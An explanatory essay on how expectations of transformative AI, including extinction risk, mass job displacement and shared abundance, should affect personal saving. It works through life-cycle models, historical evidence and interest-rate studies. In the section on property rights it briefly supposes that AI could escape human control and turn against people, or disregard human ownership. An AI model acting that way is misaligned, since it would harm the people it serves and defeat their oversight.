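Aoki and colleagues asked about inflation, economic growth, business investment, wages, skills and the use of AI, but not about household spending or saving. Their experiment therefore can't show whether people save more when they become more afraid of losing their jobs. A follow-up could test this by asking the same workers how much they planned to save and checking their bank balances a year later.

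## If you think you may not survive

If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to spend what people have saved. In the life-cycle model, people who take this danger seriously should therefore save less, but the danger has to be very large before they should stop saving altogether.

### How a chance of death enters the plan

In 1965 the economist Menahem Yaari worked out how people should plan their spending when they don't know how long they will live. In his solution, p, the chance of surviving until later, multiplies the right-hand side of the Euler equation:

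u′(c₀) = p × R × u′(c₁)

A risk of dying has the same effect as impatience. A patient person with a 15% chance of dying should plan like someone who is certain to live but cares 15% less about later wellbeing.

Forecasts of extinction usually cover a decade or more, while people quote interest rates by the year. To compare them, we need the yearly risk h that adds up to the total risk over T years:

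(1 − h)^T = 1 − total risk

A 50% risk over ten years gives an annual risk of h = 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7%. A 15% risk over twenty years gives about 0.8%. If savings earn 2% a year, the 0.8% risk cancels less than half of the reward for waiting, while the 6.7% risk is more than three times that reward.

A saver's chance of using their money depends on their total risk of dying before the date they plan to spend it. Suppose someone sees a 50% risk of dying in the next ten years and is saving for twenty years from now. They have a 50% chance of using the money if the danger passes after ten years, but only a 25% chance if the same yearly risk continues.

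### How much less to save

Suppose the person in the running example faces a 50% chance of extinction, with ordinary growth if they survive. Outside income is still 40 and the return factor is still 1.5, so the Euler equation reads:

1/(100 − s)² = 0.5 × 1.5/(40 + 1.5s)²

Taking square roots gives 40 + 1.5s = 0.866 × (100 − s), and therefore s ≈ 19.7. For any survival chance, return and outside income, the formula is:

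s = (100√(pR) − y) / (R + √(pR))

The table shows the best amount to save at different levels of risk and curvature:

| Chance of extinction | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 | 30.3 | 27.1 |
| 15% | 31.5 | 27.7 | 25.9 |
| 50% | 15.6 | 19.7 | 21.8 |
| 80% | 0 | 7.2 | 15.2 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 10.5 |

With γ = 2, a 50% chance of extinction lowers saving by about a third, and saving reaches zero only at a risk of about 89%. The 50% risk lowers saving by less than half because a person who saves less will be poorer if they survive, so each dollar will then do more good. At that risk, the person saves 19.7 and spends 80.3 now and, if they survive, 69.5 later. If they survive, a dollar spent later does a third more good than a dollar spent now, and each saved dollar grows to 1.5, so saving a dollar does twice as much good as spending it now. Since they have a 50% chance of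 surviving, the expected good from saving another dollar equals the good from spending it now.

People with high curvature especially dislike the thought of surviving with little money, so they cut their saving less in response to the risk of not surviving. People without a pension also cut their saving less. With no outside income and γ = 2, the person would save 45 if sure to survive, 37 at a 50% risk and still about 20 at a 90% risk.

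Ignoring a small risk of extinction does little harm. If the risk is 15% and the person still saves 30.3, the harm to their wellbeing is the same as losing $2 of every $1,000 they earn. If the risk is 50%, saving 30.3 is as harmful as losing about $35 per $1,000. But saving nothing at that risk is as harmful as losing about $161 per $1,000, because they may well survive with only 40 to spend.

### Nate Soares's decision

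Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, has stopped saving for retirement. In October 2026 he told a podcast from *The Atlantic* that he had a 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, from his time at Google but hadn't contributed to it for a decade (Wilkins, 2026, *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*). Soares thinks there is a more than 50% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years.

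The headlines of Wilkins's and Esposito's articles both describe him as "so sure" of this, but the odds he gave were much less certain. In the same interview, he said he didn't think extinction was inevitable and was doing everything he could to prevent it.

At exactly 50%, the person in the running example should stop saving only if their later outside income will be at least 87, which is close to what they earn now. Money they have already saved would count towards this. Soares's "more than 50%" could also mean 90%, so his decision could be right given his beliefs. But someone whose own estimate is close to 50%, and who has an ordinary pension and little wealth, should not copy him.

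Skipping contributions for a decade is expensive for someone who survives. If a worker planned to pay the same amount into a fund every year for forty years but skips the first ten, they retire with about a third less than planned at a real return of 2%, and 45% less at 5%. The loss is this large because the earliest contributions would have had the longest time to grow.

One reply to Annapurna argues that even someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years needs a plan for the other 20%, when they would have their whole life ahead of them. In the running example, the best amount to save at an 80% risk is 7.2. So the person should still save something, as the reply argues, but not as much as before.

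The two-year deadline weakens the reply further. At a 2% return, a worker who skips only the first two of forty years' contributions retires with about 7% less. Someone confident about the date could therefore pause saving, then start again if they were still alive. This is reasonable only if they will still have a job and will actually resume. If they keep postponing the expected date by two years, they may never do so.

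Even if humanity survives, AI might take most people's jobs. If the person faces a 50% chance of extinction and is sure to lose their job otherwise, they should save 32.4, assuming outside income of 10 and the ordinary return. That is more than they would save if they didn't expect transformative AI.

### Planning only for the futures in which planning matters

Some people argue that savers should assume humanity will survive, because if everyone dies, it makes no difference how much anyone saved. When only one card can save a losing hand, card players play as though they will draw it, for the same reason. Under that assumption, the person in the running example would save 30.3 whatever the risk of extinction.

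For some decisions, this rule gives the same answer as the Euler equation. Suppose the person has decided to save 20 and must choose between two retirement funds. Extinction would make both worthless, so the risk of it lowers the expected benefit of each by the same proportion and can't change which is better. They should therefore choose as if they were certain to survive.

The card players' rule gives the wrong answer when someone is deciding how much to save. A card player gets nothing from a lost hand, but a person enjoys what they spend today even if they die in ten years. If they put off a trip with their children to save for a retirement they never reach, they miss the trip, a loss that expected utility includes but the card players' rule ignores.

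Following the rule, which ignores the danger of extinction, costs a person $2 per $1,000 if the risk is 15%, $35 if it is 50%, and about $230 if it is 90%. The rule is therefore a good shortcut for people who think extinction is unlikely, but a bad one for people who are nearly certain of it.

A saver might still prefer the rule because they dread being old and poor much more than dying with money in the bank. That dread is a reason to use a higher γ. With γ = 4, a 50% risk lowers saving by only about a fifth.

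### Heirs, insurance and extinction

A person who dies can leave their savings to their children, so the money isn't wasted. Suppose a parent has a 50% chance of dying from an illness before retirement, and thinks a dollar left to their children would do half as much good as one they lived to spend themselves. The multiplier in the Euler equation is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the parent should save 25.8. If the 50% risk is of extinction, the children would die too, so the multiplier is 0.5 and the parent should save only 19.7.

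An annuity pays a person an income for life. The insurer can pay survivors more than they would have earned by investing alone, because it keeps the money of customers who die early. Yaari showed that if the annuity is fairly priced, the survival chance drops out of the Euler equation, because the higher payment to survivors exactly offsets the risk of getting nothing.

If half of an insurer's customers will die before retirement, an annuity that pays only the survivors can give them 3 dollars for each dollar they saved, instead of 1.5. The person in the running example, with no heirs, would then save 19.5, almost the same as without the annuity, but would have 98.6 to spend if they survived, instead of 69.5. No insurer can offer such an annuity for extinction risk, because its customers would either all live or all die, so there would never be savings from the dead to share among survivors.

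One person's illness doesn't affect the economy, either, whereas widespread fear of extinction could lower total saving and push up interest rates.

### Saving and the fear of nuclear war

The fear of nuclear war is the closest historical parallel to the fear of extinction from AI, because a large war could have killed people's heirs along with them. In a Gallup poll at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. By 1989, 29% did.

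If people responded to the fear of nuclear war as the model suggests, they should have saved less when that fear was high. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) tested this by adding a measure of the perceived threat to a standard equation for how much Americans save. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets closer to midnight when its experts think the danger has grown. Slemrod did not consider the tests conclusive.

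A follow-up paper, *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings* (Russett et al., 1994), added a newly compiled series of opinion surveys. It found that expectations of war significantly lowered saving in much, but not all, of the period from 1948 to 1993.

Studies that track a whole country over time can't easily separate the effect of fear on saving from the effects of the higher military spending, inflation or new taxes that international crises can also bring. The public's fear also may not have changed enough to matter. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed four decades of research and concluded that ordinary people's beliefs about nuclear war had changed very little and that most people carried on as normal. This is a particular problem when the Doomsday Clock is used to measure fear, since experts can move it without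 the public becoming any more afraid.

Most of the large fall in fear that Gallup measured came after Fiske wrote, but it doesn't settle whether fear affects saving. Americans saved a smaller share of their income in 1989 than in 1983, when they were more afraid, so other influences on saving must have been stronger.

Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, avoided some of these problems by comparing individuals. They used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 that asked people how likely they thought nuclear war was and whether they were saving. People who thought war was more likely were less likely to be adding to their savings and more likely to be drawing them down. They also planned to save less, compared with what they were saving already.

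These differences remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. The surveys are better evidence than the national figures because all the respondents faced the same taxes and inflation. But people's fears were not randomly assigned. Someone who is generally gloomy, or who thinks little about the future, might both expect a war and save little, and survey questions may not fully capture such traits.

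### Mistaken beliefs about survival

Many young people save as if they faced a risk that doesn't exist. *YOLO* (Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, 2019) examines how long Americans expect to live and how this affects their saving. It surveyed nearly 5,000 people aged 28, 38, 48, 58, 68 or 78, asking them to estimate their chance of living at least another one, two, five or ten years.

Heimer and colleagues found that young people underestimated their chances of survival and old people overestimated theirs. The average 28-year-old man put his chance of living another five years at 92.8%, when the true figure was 99.4%. A typical 68-year-old put their chance of reaching 78 at 82.4%, when the true figure was 71.4%. Young people seemed to give too much weight to rare and vivid causes of death, such as plane crashes.

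The young man overestimates his yearly risk of death by about 1.4 percentage points. If he made the same error for each of the next ten years, it would affect his saving about as much as a 13% chance of extinction within the decade.

Heimer and colleagues replaced the true survival rates in their life-cycle model with people's own beliefs about their survival. This made the young save 26% less and retirees spend their savings 27% more slowly. The size of these effects depends heavily on the model. In an earlier version of the research, people reached retirement with only 10% less saved.

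The survey itself gives more direct evidence, though only of a correlation. People who misjudged their chances of survival by more were more likely to save nothing, even compared with others of similar income and education. This link was at least as strong as the one between saving and financial literacy. Heimer and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to change people's beliefs about death in an experiment, but they did give half of the respondents accurate survival statistics for people about their age. This made little difference to their answers. If fears about AI are as hard to shift, a reassuring forecast won't affect people's saving much.

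### When AIDS treatment came to Malawi

The best evidence that survival risk changes saving comes from Malawi, where a new treatment suddenly made early death less likely. In 2004, the government began offering free antiretroviral therapy, which slows the progress of AIDS. Until about 2008, most people in a long-running survey of rural families lived at least 25 kilometres from the nearest clinic with the drugs. The median distance then fell to about 9 kilometres.

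In *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment in Malawi*, Baranov and Kohler followed the same people from 2006 to 2010 and compared those who lived near a clinic with those who lived further away. If distance from the clinic had no other connection with changes in saving, any new difference in saving between the two groups should come from the AIDS treatment.

Before the treatment arrived, only 20% of people had any savings, and people near the clinics were no more likely to have them. By 2010, living 5.8 kilometres closer than average raised the chance of having savings by 10 percentage points. Baranov and Kohler estimate that it raised the saving rate by 3 to 4 points. Living closer also made people expect to live about six years longer.

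The effect on saving was at least as large among people who had tested negative for HIV, and reported earnings did not rise, which suggests that saving did not increase simply because treatment let sick people work again. People without HIV benefited because treatment would make a later infection less deadly. Parents near the clinics also spent more on their children's education but no more on clothes, as we would expect if they were thinking further ahead.

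In theory, expecting to live longer could raise or lower saving. People who expect to live longer need more money for old age, but they may also have more healthy years in which to earn it. Some Malawians may also have been saving for funerals or for an illness, both of which the treatment made less likely. The increase in saving suggests that these reasons to save less were weaker than the incentive to save for a longer future.

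Some doubts about the cause remain. The survey has no data on savings before 2006, so Baranov and Kohler estimated earlier savings from other information to check whether savings were already growing faster near the clinics. The treatment also improved people's mental health, which may have helped them work harder on their farms. The savings data covered only money, such as cash and bank deposits. An index of household possessions and livestock fell slightly near the clinics, so some people may have sold goods for cash instead of saving more overall.

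Malawians also had much more vivid reminders of the danger than people who worry about AI. They typically attended three funerals a month and had known two people who died of AIDS in the past year. On average they put their own chance of dying within five years at 39%, about four times the true risk for people in their late thirties. A treatment at a nearby clinic gave them a concrete reason to revise that estimate. Many people may think the risk from AI is high but not feel it strongly enough to change how much they save, because nobody has yet seen an AI cause an extinction.

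## What money may buy afterwards

If an extra dollar does little good for people who survive and become rich, they will have little use for savings. In the running example, someone whose spending rises from 100 to 1,000 gets only a hundredth as much good from an extra dollar as before. That figure assumes they keep buying the kinds of things people buy now. But AI might invent new things worth paying for, and some existing things might stay so scarce that rich people still compete for them.

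### New things to buy

Philip Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, a talk on economic growth, imagines a society whose only good is horses. Its economists would find that each extra horse adds less to a person's wellbeing, and that even unlimited horses couldn't raise it above some ceiling. Yet a middle-class American seems better off than a middle-class person in a country where everyone has a million horses and nothing else. (Trammell compares people in the middle of each society so that the pleasure of being richer than the neighbours doesn't affect the answer.)

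Trammell's model therefore counts wellbeing separately for each kind of good. With γ = 2, suppose x units of a good give a person wellbeing of 1 − 1/x, and every unit costs a dollar. If there are N kinds of goods, a person with c dollars does best to spend c/N on each. Then:

wellbeing = N × (1 − N/c)

value of an extra dollar = (N/c)²

A person with $100 to spend on 10 kinds of goods has a wellbeing of 9, and unlimited money would raise it only to 10. If inventors doubled the number of kinds to 20, the same $100 would give a wellbeing of 16. An extra dollar would also raise wellbeing four times as much as before, because the person could afford only 5 units of each good instead of 10.

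This could reverse the advice to someone who expects shared abundance. Suppose the person in the running example will have outside income of 1,000, and each saved dollar grows to 5 dollars. The best plan depends on how many new kinds of goods appear:

| Kinds of goods later, compared with now | Good done by the first dollar saved, compared with spending it now | Best saving |
|---|---|---|
| The same | One twentieth | 0 |
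| Twice as many | One fifth | 0 |
| 5 times as many | 1.25 times | 7 |
| 10 times as many | 5 times | 45 |

Many new products wouldn't count towards these totals. Trammell's example is a loaf of bread twice the normal size, which gives people nothing they couldn't get by buying two normal loaves. New goods that cost almost nothing wouldn't keep money valuable either. A free AI tutor could greatly improve a child's life without giving the parents any reason to have saved.

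Trammell's theory might explain an old puzzle about γ. People accept much lower returns on bonds than on shares, as if they had a high γ and hated risk. But they also save for a future in which they expect to be richer, as if they had a low γ and hardly minded uneven spending. If they expect new goods, both choices make sense. For a patient person in Trammell's model:

interest rate = γ × (growth of spending − growth in kinds of goods)

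Suppose spending grows by 2% a year, the number of kinds of goods grows by 1%, and the interest rate is 2%. Then γ is 2, but an economist who ignored new goods would calculate it as 1. The abstract of Trammell's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), makes the same point that people can have good reason to save a lot even if the value of extra spending falls steeply today. But Trammell doesn't claim that new goods are the main explanation. People might also save because they expect to develop expensive habits or want to keep up with richer neighbours.

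Trammell guesses that an extra dollar would still lose value if AI made growth much faster. In a forum comment, he wrote that new goods have historically slowed this loss but not prevented it. His comment is a judgement about history rather than a measurement, but the table gives some reason for caution. If incomes were ten times higher, the number of genuinely different goods would have to grow about 4.5 times before this person should save anything.

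Longer life could be an exception, as another commenter suggested and Trammell agreed. If people could buy extra decades of life, they would have more years to pay for, so a dollar could become more valuable. In the ordinary-growth case, doubling the length of the later period raises the best amount to save from 30 to 42, even if the pension continues throughout. The effect would depend on the treatment's price and on whether people could work during the extra years.

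### What would stay scarce

Machines can't make more human attention. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, told Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026 that he expects some goods to stay scarce because buyers care that a person was involved. A clinic might automate its paperwork and tests, for example, while patients still pay extra to hear a diagnosis from a doctor.

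Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more when they believed a person, rather than AI, had made it. When they learned that there were 500 copies instead of one, they offered much less for the human-made print but no less for the AI-made one. Imas thinks they valued a connection with the artist, which the extra copies weakened. Imas also cites Starbucks, which concluded that cutting staff and automating its shops had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas. These cases show that some people will pay for human involvement now, but not what share of their income people would spend on it if they were much richer.

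Trammell expects that share to stay small. As people grew richer in the past, they invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. A Mongolian of the distant past who imagined a much richer future might have predicted instead that people would soon have enough horses, yogurt and yurts, and spend the rest of their money on singers. Imas agrees that new goods could absorb spending again, but says economists lack the data to predict whether they will.

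If human services do stay scarce, savings may buy fewer of them than investment returns suggest. Trammell points out that one robot might become many within a year while the number of ballerinas stayed the same. If a person's savings grow fivefold but so do the wages of the carers they want to hire, their savings buy the same hours of care as before, so their return factor is 1. Expensive care is therefore a reason to save a little more. With a pension that buys 40 in either case, this person should save 30, compared with 25 if their savings bought five times as much.

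Beautiful land would be scarce too, but most land might not be. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, written with Patel, Trammell expects the very rich to bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach but take no interest in ordinary family houses around Kansas City. The price of a typical American house currently buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Ordinary land could also become scarce if solar panels and robot factories eventually covered much of the earth. Unless that happens, people who want an ordinary home have less reason to fear being outbid by the very rich than people who want a famous view.

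Status is always scarce, because only one person can be the richest in the room. Suppose the person in the running example cares only about how their spending compares with the average, and everyone becomes ten times richer. An extra dollar would then do a tenth as much good as today, rather than a hundredth. If savings grow fivefold, a dollar saved would do half as much good as a dollar spent now, so the person still shouldn't save.

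Someone who expects a smaller share of the new wealth might decide differently. If they expect to have only 500 to spend when the average person has 1,000, they should save 17 to catch up, or nothing if they don't care how much other people spend.

### Whether wealth would fix your place

Rudolf Laine argues, in the essay mentioned earlier, that capital will matter more than ever after AGI. He observes that rich people now find it surprisingly hard to buy talent. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he started his rocket company, Blue Origin, in 2000, but SpaceX still overtook it. Exceptional people are hard to identify, and many care more about their work than about pay. An AI worker, by contrast, is available to anyone who pays for the computers, in as many copies as they can afford. Money would then buy results more easily, while people without money would lose their best way of rising.

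Trammell and Patel explain why such a gap might keep growing. Today, when rich people build more capital, they also make workers more valuable, because extra tools are of little use without more people to use them. Wages rise and the return on capital falls, which limits inequality. If robots could use the tools, this limit would disappear, and nearly everything would eventually belong to people who started rich, saved most of their income and invested for long-run growth.

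Saving a little more would barely change an ordinary person's rank in that world. Suppose one person has $10,000, another has $10 million, and both earn 30% a year. After ten years they have about $138,000 and $138 million, so the second is still a thousand times richer. If the richer person earns 35% from better investments, they end up about 1,460 times richer. But the first person still has nearly fourteen times their starting amount, which could make a large difference to how they live. Trammell and Patel direct their advice to save and take risks only at readers who care about their share of the world's wealth rather than how much they will have to spend.

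Laine accepts that his argument raises the stakes of personal finance over the next two to ten years, but he didn't write the essay as advice to save. His main worry is that states and companies will have less reason to care about people they no longer need as workers. He hopes readers will do something ambitious while individuals can still influence events, and says he would be sad if they took jobs in finance instead. Asked what a bystander should build up, he put social connections above money.

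Some of Laine's critics think saving for such a future would be a mistake even if he is right about power. One argues that someone who saves half their income today may have to live in a cheap apartment instead of a nice house, while someone who owned a planet full of superintelligent servants would hardly notice losing half of it.

With γ = 2, the critic is clearly right, because cutting spending from 100 to 50 does ten thousand times as much harm as cutting it from 1,000,000 to 500,000. With logarithmic utility, the two cuts do equal harm, because each halves spending. Another commenter argues that a person needs only one wish with logarithmic utility for wealth after AGI to be worth having. That wish might be for a longer life, a more capable mind, or the chance to help others. For most people, the utility of a comfortable home seems unlikely to be logarithmic, so the critic's argument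 is strong for someone saving only for their own comfort but weaker for someone saving to give money away.

In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander also argues that people should worry less about their place. Even if a few people end up owning almost everything, he argues, the rest will be fine because some of the owners will be generous. Dario Amodei, for example, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

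The smaller the share of their wealth the owners gave away, the richer they would have to be to provide for everyone else. Laine calculated that American billionaires' fortunes would have to double sixteen times, growing about 65,000-fold, before 1% of their wealth could give every person on Earth $500,000. Until then, a person with no income couldn't rely on this generosity, and modest savings could matter a great deal.

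### Whether anyone would honour the savings

A share certificate is useful only while someone enforces the owner's rights. *On owning galaxies* argues that superintelligent AI would have no reason to enforce them. The essay compares human owners to the Aztecs, who were rich in gold but couldn't defend it from the Spanish. Even if AIs respected one another's property, they might not respect humans' property. And an AI that cared about humanity might see no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived.

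Alexander replied that money could survive if companies succeed in making AI follow instructions much like today's, such as serving users well and obeying the law. Existing governments and businesses would then manage the change. Many of the people in charge would be rich and want to protect what they own, and they would have little time to invent a different system. Another commenter objected that new rulers often replace old elites when technology changes, so a small group that controlled the AI might ignore ordinary shareholders.

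Both sides agree that savings would be worthless if AI escaped human control and turned against people. They disagree about what happens otherwise, and history offers little guidance about property in a world run by machines. The essay's claim that property couldn't survive is too confident, since it assumes that AI will either seize power or redistribute everything. Alexander's reply presents the survival of property only as a possibility and doesn't show that it is likely.

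This danger affects how much to save in the same way as extinction. If the person in the running example is sure of their pension but sees a 50% chance that someone will seize all their savings, they should save 19.7, as they would with a 50% chance of extinction. Being certain to lose half their savings would affect the decision much less. They would still save 28.8, because they would need more savings to make up for the loss.

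### If governments share the wealth

Public redistribution could replace private savings even if money kept its value. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares several ways to redistribute. A government could pay everyone cash, provide free housing and food, give each citizen shares, or own the shares itself and distribute the dividends.

Suppose any one of these schemes gives the person in the running example 60 later, on top of their pension of 40. At the ordinary return, the amount they should save falls from 30.3 to 8.2. If the government reduces the payment by 50 cents for every dollar their savings are worth by then, they should save nothing. So the rules about who qualifies can matter as much as the size of the payment.

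The schemes differ more in how easily someone could take the benefit away. A later government could stop sending cheques, and Imas worries that people who can no longer earn a living would depend on whoever holds power. Citizens who own shares would receive dividends directly and could vote as shareholders, even if the company moved abroad. But a government can also tax or confiscate shares, so owning them makes the income safer but not guaranteed.

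Trammell and Ho don't think payments must collapse once workers lose their economic power. Rich countries already support many people whose labour employers don't value highly, especially the elderly. But these countries still depend on workers for most of what they produce, so their record can't show what governments would do if they no longer needed workers.

Raising the money could also become harder. Trammell and Patel argue that democracies would have less reason to let people keep large fortunes as a reward for hard work, but that owners could move new investment abroad much faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and, after a tax rise in one, puts all new money into the other. With returns of 5% a year, the second country would have twice as much of the capital as the first after around a decade. With returns of 100%, this would take at most a year. A government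 that could tax wealth easily today might therefore need agreements with other countries to keep doing so.

### When everyone saves to get ahead

If control of AI depends on wealth, each household has a reason to save more than its neighbours. Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* models what happens when they all try to. The households start with equal wealth and the same forecast of when transformative AI might arrive.

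When it arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and AI replaces all human workers. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the wages now go to whoever controls the AI. Maresca divides this AI labour according to each household's wealth on the day the technology arrives:

household's share ∝ (household's wealth / average wealth)^λ

The parameter λ (lambda) sets how strongly a household's share depends on its wealth. At λ = 0, every household gets an equal share. At λ = 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more, and at λ = 2 it gets 21% more. Maresca doesn't specify whether the rich would get their larger share through markets or through politics.

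An extra dollar of capital now brings two rewards. It earns the usual return, and it secures a larger share of AI income if the technology arrives. In words, the Euler equation becomes:

value of a dollar spent now = value of its usual return + chance that AI arrives × value of the extra AI income it secures

If 100 households each own 100 and AI labour will earn 6,000 a year, then at λ = 1 each household expects to receive 60. If only one household saves another 10, its income from AI rises to about 66. If they all save another 10, each still owns one hundredth of the wealth and receives 60, so they have all given up spending without getting ahead. But none can safely stop, because a household that saved less than the others would fall behind.

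This competition pushes up interest rates. In the model, capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour but loans do not, so nobody will lend unless the interest makes up for the AI income they would forgo. Maresca calculated one-year interest rates using two forecasts. One roughly follows the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, and the other comes from the prediction site Metaculus and makes an early arrival more likely:

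| λ | Cotra forecast | Metaculus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% |

Most of the increase comes from making wealth matter at all, and raising λ further adds little. The return on capital itself falls as households build more of it, so savers accept a poor return in exchange for a chance at AI income. At λ = 1, households at first save about 80% of the economy's output. Maresca calls this extreme and expects real households to respond much less. At λ = 0, they at first spend more than the economy produces because they expect to be richer later.

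The assumption that everyone has the same beliefs matters a lot for an individual. If only a few people expected transformative AI, they could get a larger share by saving more, because the others wouldn't increase their own saving in response. But small savers would gain little if λ were high. Someone with a tenth of the average wealth would get a tenth of an average share at λ = 1, but only a ten-thousandth at λ = 4.

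A commenter on a summary of the model objected that this saving isn't wasted, because it pays for data centres and other equipment, and more investment could bring transformative AI and its benefits sooner. Maresca called the criticism reasonable and agreed that the model misses this link, since its households can't affect how soon AI arrives. He said that both effects are probably real and that he had set out to study the race. He added that even if AI never came, the extra capital would let people spend more later.

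The objection weakens the claim that competitive saving makes everyone worse off, but not the claim that it leaves their ranks unchanged, because a household can gain from a larger economy without moving ahead of anyone. The case for competitive saving is also weaker than the model implies. In the model, every owner of capital gets a share of AI labour, whatever kind of capital they own, whereas in reality someone who owned a delivery van might get nothing.

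### What an extra $10,000 would do

Suppose someone earns $60,000 a year and currently spends about $41,800 of it, as in the ordinary-growth case. They have another $10,000, which they can either spend over the next twenty years, at $500 a year, or save for the twenty years after that. The $10,000 grows to $15,000 at the ordinary return and $50,000 at the high one. With γ = 2, saving it compares with spending it as follows:

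| What happens later | Yearly spending without the $10,000 | Extra spending a year | Good done by saving, compared with spending now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement, high return | $12,000 | $2,500 | 51 times |
| Displacement, ordinary return | $12,000 | $750 | 17 times |
| Ordinary growth | $51,300 | $750 | About the same |
| Shared abundance, same goods as today | $600,000 | $2,500 | One fortieth |
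| Shared abundance, only rank matters | $600,000 | $2,500 | One quarter |
| Shared abundance, 10 times as many kinds of goods | $600,000 | $2,500 | 2.4 times |
| Extinction, or someone seizes all savings | Nothing, or whatever others provide | Nothing | None |

The money matters most to someone who has lost their wages, has no other savings and lives on a public payment of $12,000, provided they get to keep it. Trammell thinks high returns would often accompany mass automation, so even small savings could rescue many people. The second row shows that the $10,000 would still be very valuable without high returns.

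For someone who is already rich, the money matters only if there is something new and expensive to buy. It could suddenly start to matter if an important purchase had a fixed price. If a treatment that added twenty healthy years cost $50,000, the savings in the high-return case would pay for it, but they would make no such difference to someone who could already afford it or whose government provided it free.

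## What interest rates say, and what to do if you disagree

People who expect AI to make them rich or kill them within twenty years have little reason to save. If enough people thought this way, they would lend less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. Some economists therefore use interest rates as a rough guide to how many investors expect transformative AI. Anyone who thinks investors underestimate its likelihood can borrow at today's rates or bet that rates will rise.

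### From saving to interest rates

So far, the person in the running example has taken the return as given and chosen how much to save. A whole economy can't do that, because every loan needs a lender. If everyone wants to borrow because they expect to be richer later, the interest rate has to rise until enough people are willing to lend.

To see by how much, apply the Euler equation to a single year. Let r be the real interest rate, g the growth of spending, h the yearly risk of extinction and ρ (rho) impatience, so that ρ = 1% means caring about 1% less for each year of waiting. Then:

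1/c^γ = (1 − h)/(1 + ρ) × (1 + r) × 1/(c × (1 + g))^γ

The c cancels, which leaves:

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ / (1 − h)

When all the rates are small, this is close to:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × growth + yearly extinction risk

Under ordinary growth, the person in the running example spends 22% more later than now, which is growth of about 1% a year over twenty years. With γ = 2 and no impatience, the formula gives 2 × 1% = 2%, the return we assumed.

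Suppose everyone is sure that AI will make their spending grow by 30% a year. The full equation gives 1.3² = 1.69, an interest rate of 69%. The approximation gives 60%, which is too low because it works only for small numbers. With logarithmic utility and 1% impatience, the rate is 31%. If people instead feared a 50% risk of extinction over ten years, the rate would rise from the ordinary 2% to about 9%.

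Uncertainty about growth lowers interest rates. Suppose people with γ = 2 think their spending is equally likely to grow by 30% or fall by 20% next year. The average is 5% growth, and if that were certain, the interest rate would be about 10%. But because they fear the possible fall, the rate would be about −7%, which means they would pay to keep some money safe.

### Why low rates seemed to rule out early AI

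*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real rates are a better guide to investors' expectations than share prices. The prospect of either fast growth or extinction would raise interest rates, but the two could move share prices in opposite directions. Even the prospect of fast growth might lower share prices, because investors value a future profit less when interest rates are high.

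When Chow and colleagues first posted the argument in January 2023, the American government could borrow for thirty years at 1.6% above inflation. They calculated how much higher that rate should be if investors expected transformative AI, assuming logarithmic utility, a 15% chance that the AI would cause extinction and 30% yearly growth if it didn't:

| Investors' forecast | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
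|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% chance by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points |

The odds of extinction hardly changed the rate. At the 45% forecast, it was 5.8% if the AI was certain to be safe and 6.3% if it was certain to kill everyone. Since real rates in their data had never passed 5%, they concluded that investors were putting very little weight on transformative AI within ten years.

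This conclusion depends on interest rates rising when people expect growth. To test that, Chow and colleagues used professional forecasts of ten-year growth and inflation from 89 countries. They measured real rates both from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and from ordinary bonds after subtracting the inflation that forecasters expected. They also subtracted an estimate of the risk that a government would default.

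Real rates were higher where and when forecasters expected more growth. Among countries with inflation-linked bonds, each extra percentage point of expected consumption growth went with a real rate 0.65 points higher. In regressions that compared changes in rates with changes in forecasts, the average was about half a point. In the formula, that corresponds to a γ of about 0.5, far below the 2 in the running example. Even at that value, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add roughly 15 points to interest rates.

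Expected growth explained only between 1% and 27% of the variation in these regressions, so other factors matter more in normal times. None of these countries comes close to 30% growth, and a pattern among forecasts of 2% and 4% may not hold at that level. There is even less evidence on extinction. Chow and colleagues found essentially none on how the danger of extinction affects interest rates themselves, and they cite studies of individuals instead. For example, people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

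### Rates have risen since

The 10-year American real yield, the yearly return above inflation from holding a 10-year US government bond to maturity, was 1.6% at the end of 2022. On 2 December 2026 it was 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Other large economies have seen similar rises. Robertson's *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reported in August that real borrowing costs had reached their highest level in more than a decade, as governments and AI companies sold more bonds.

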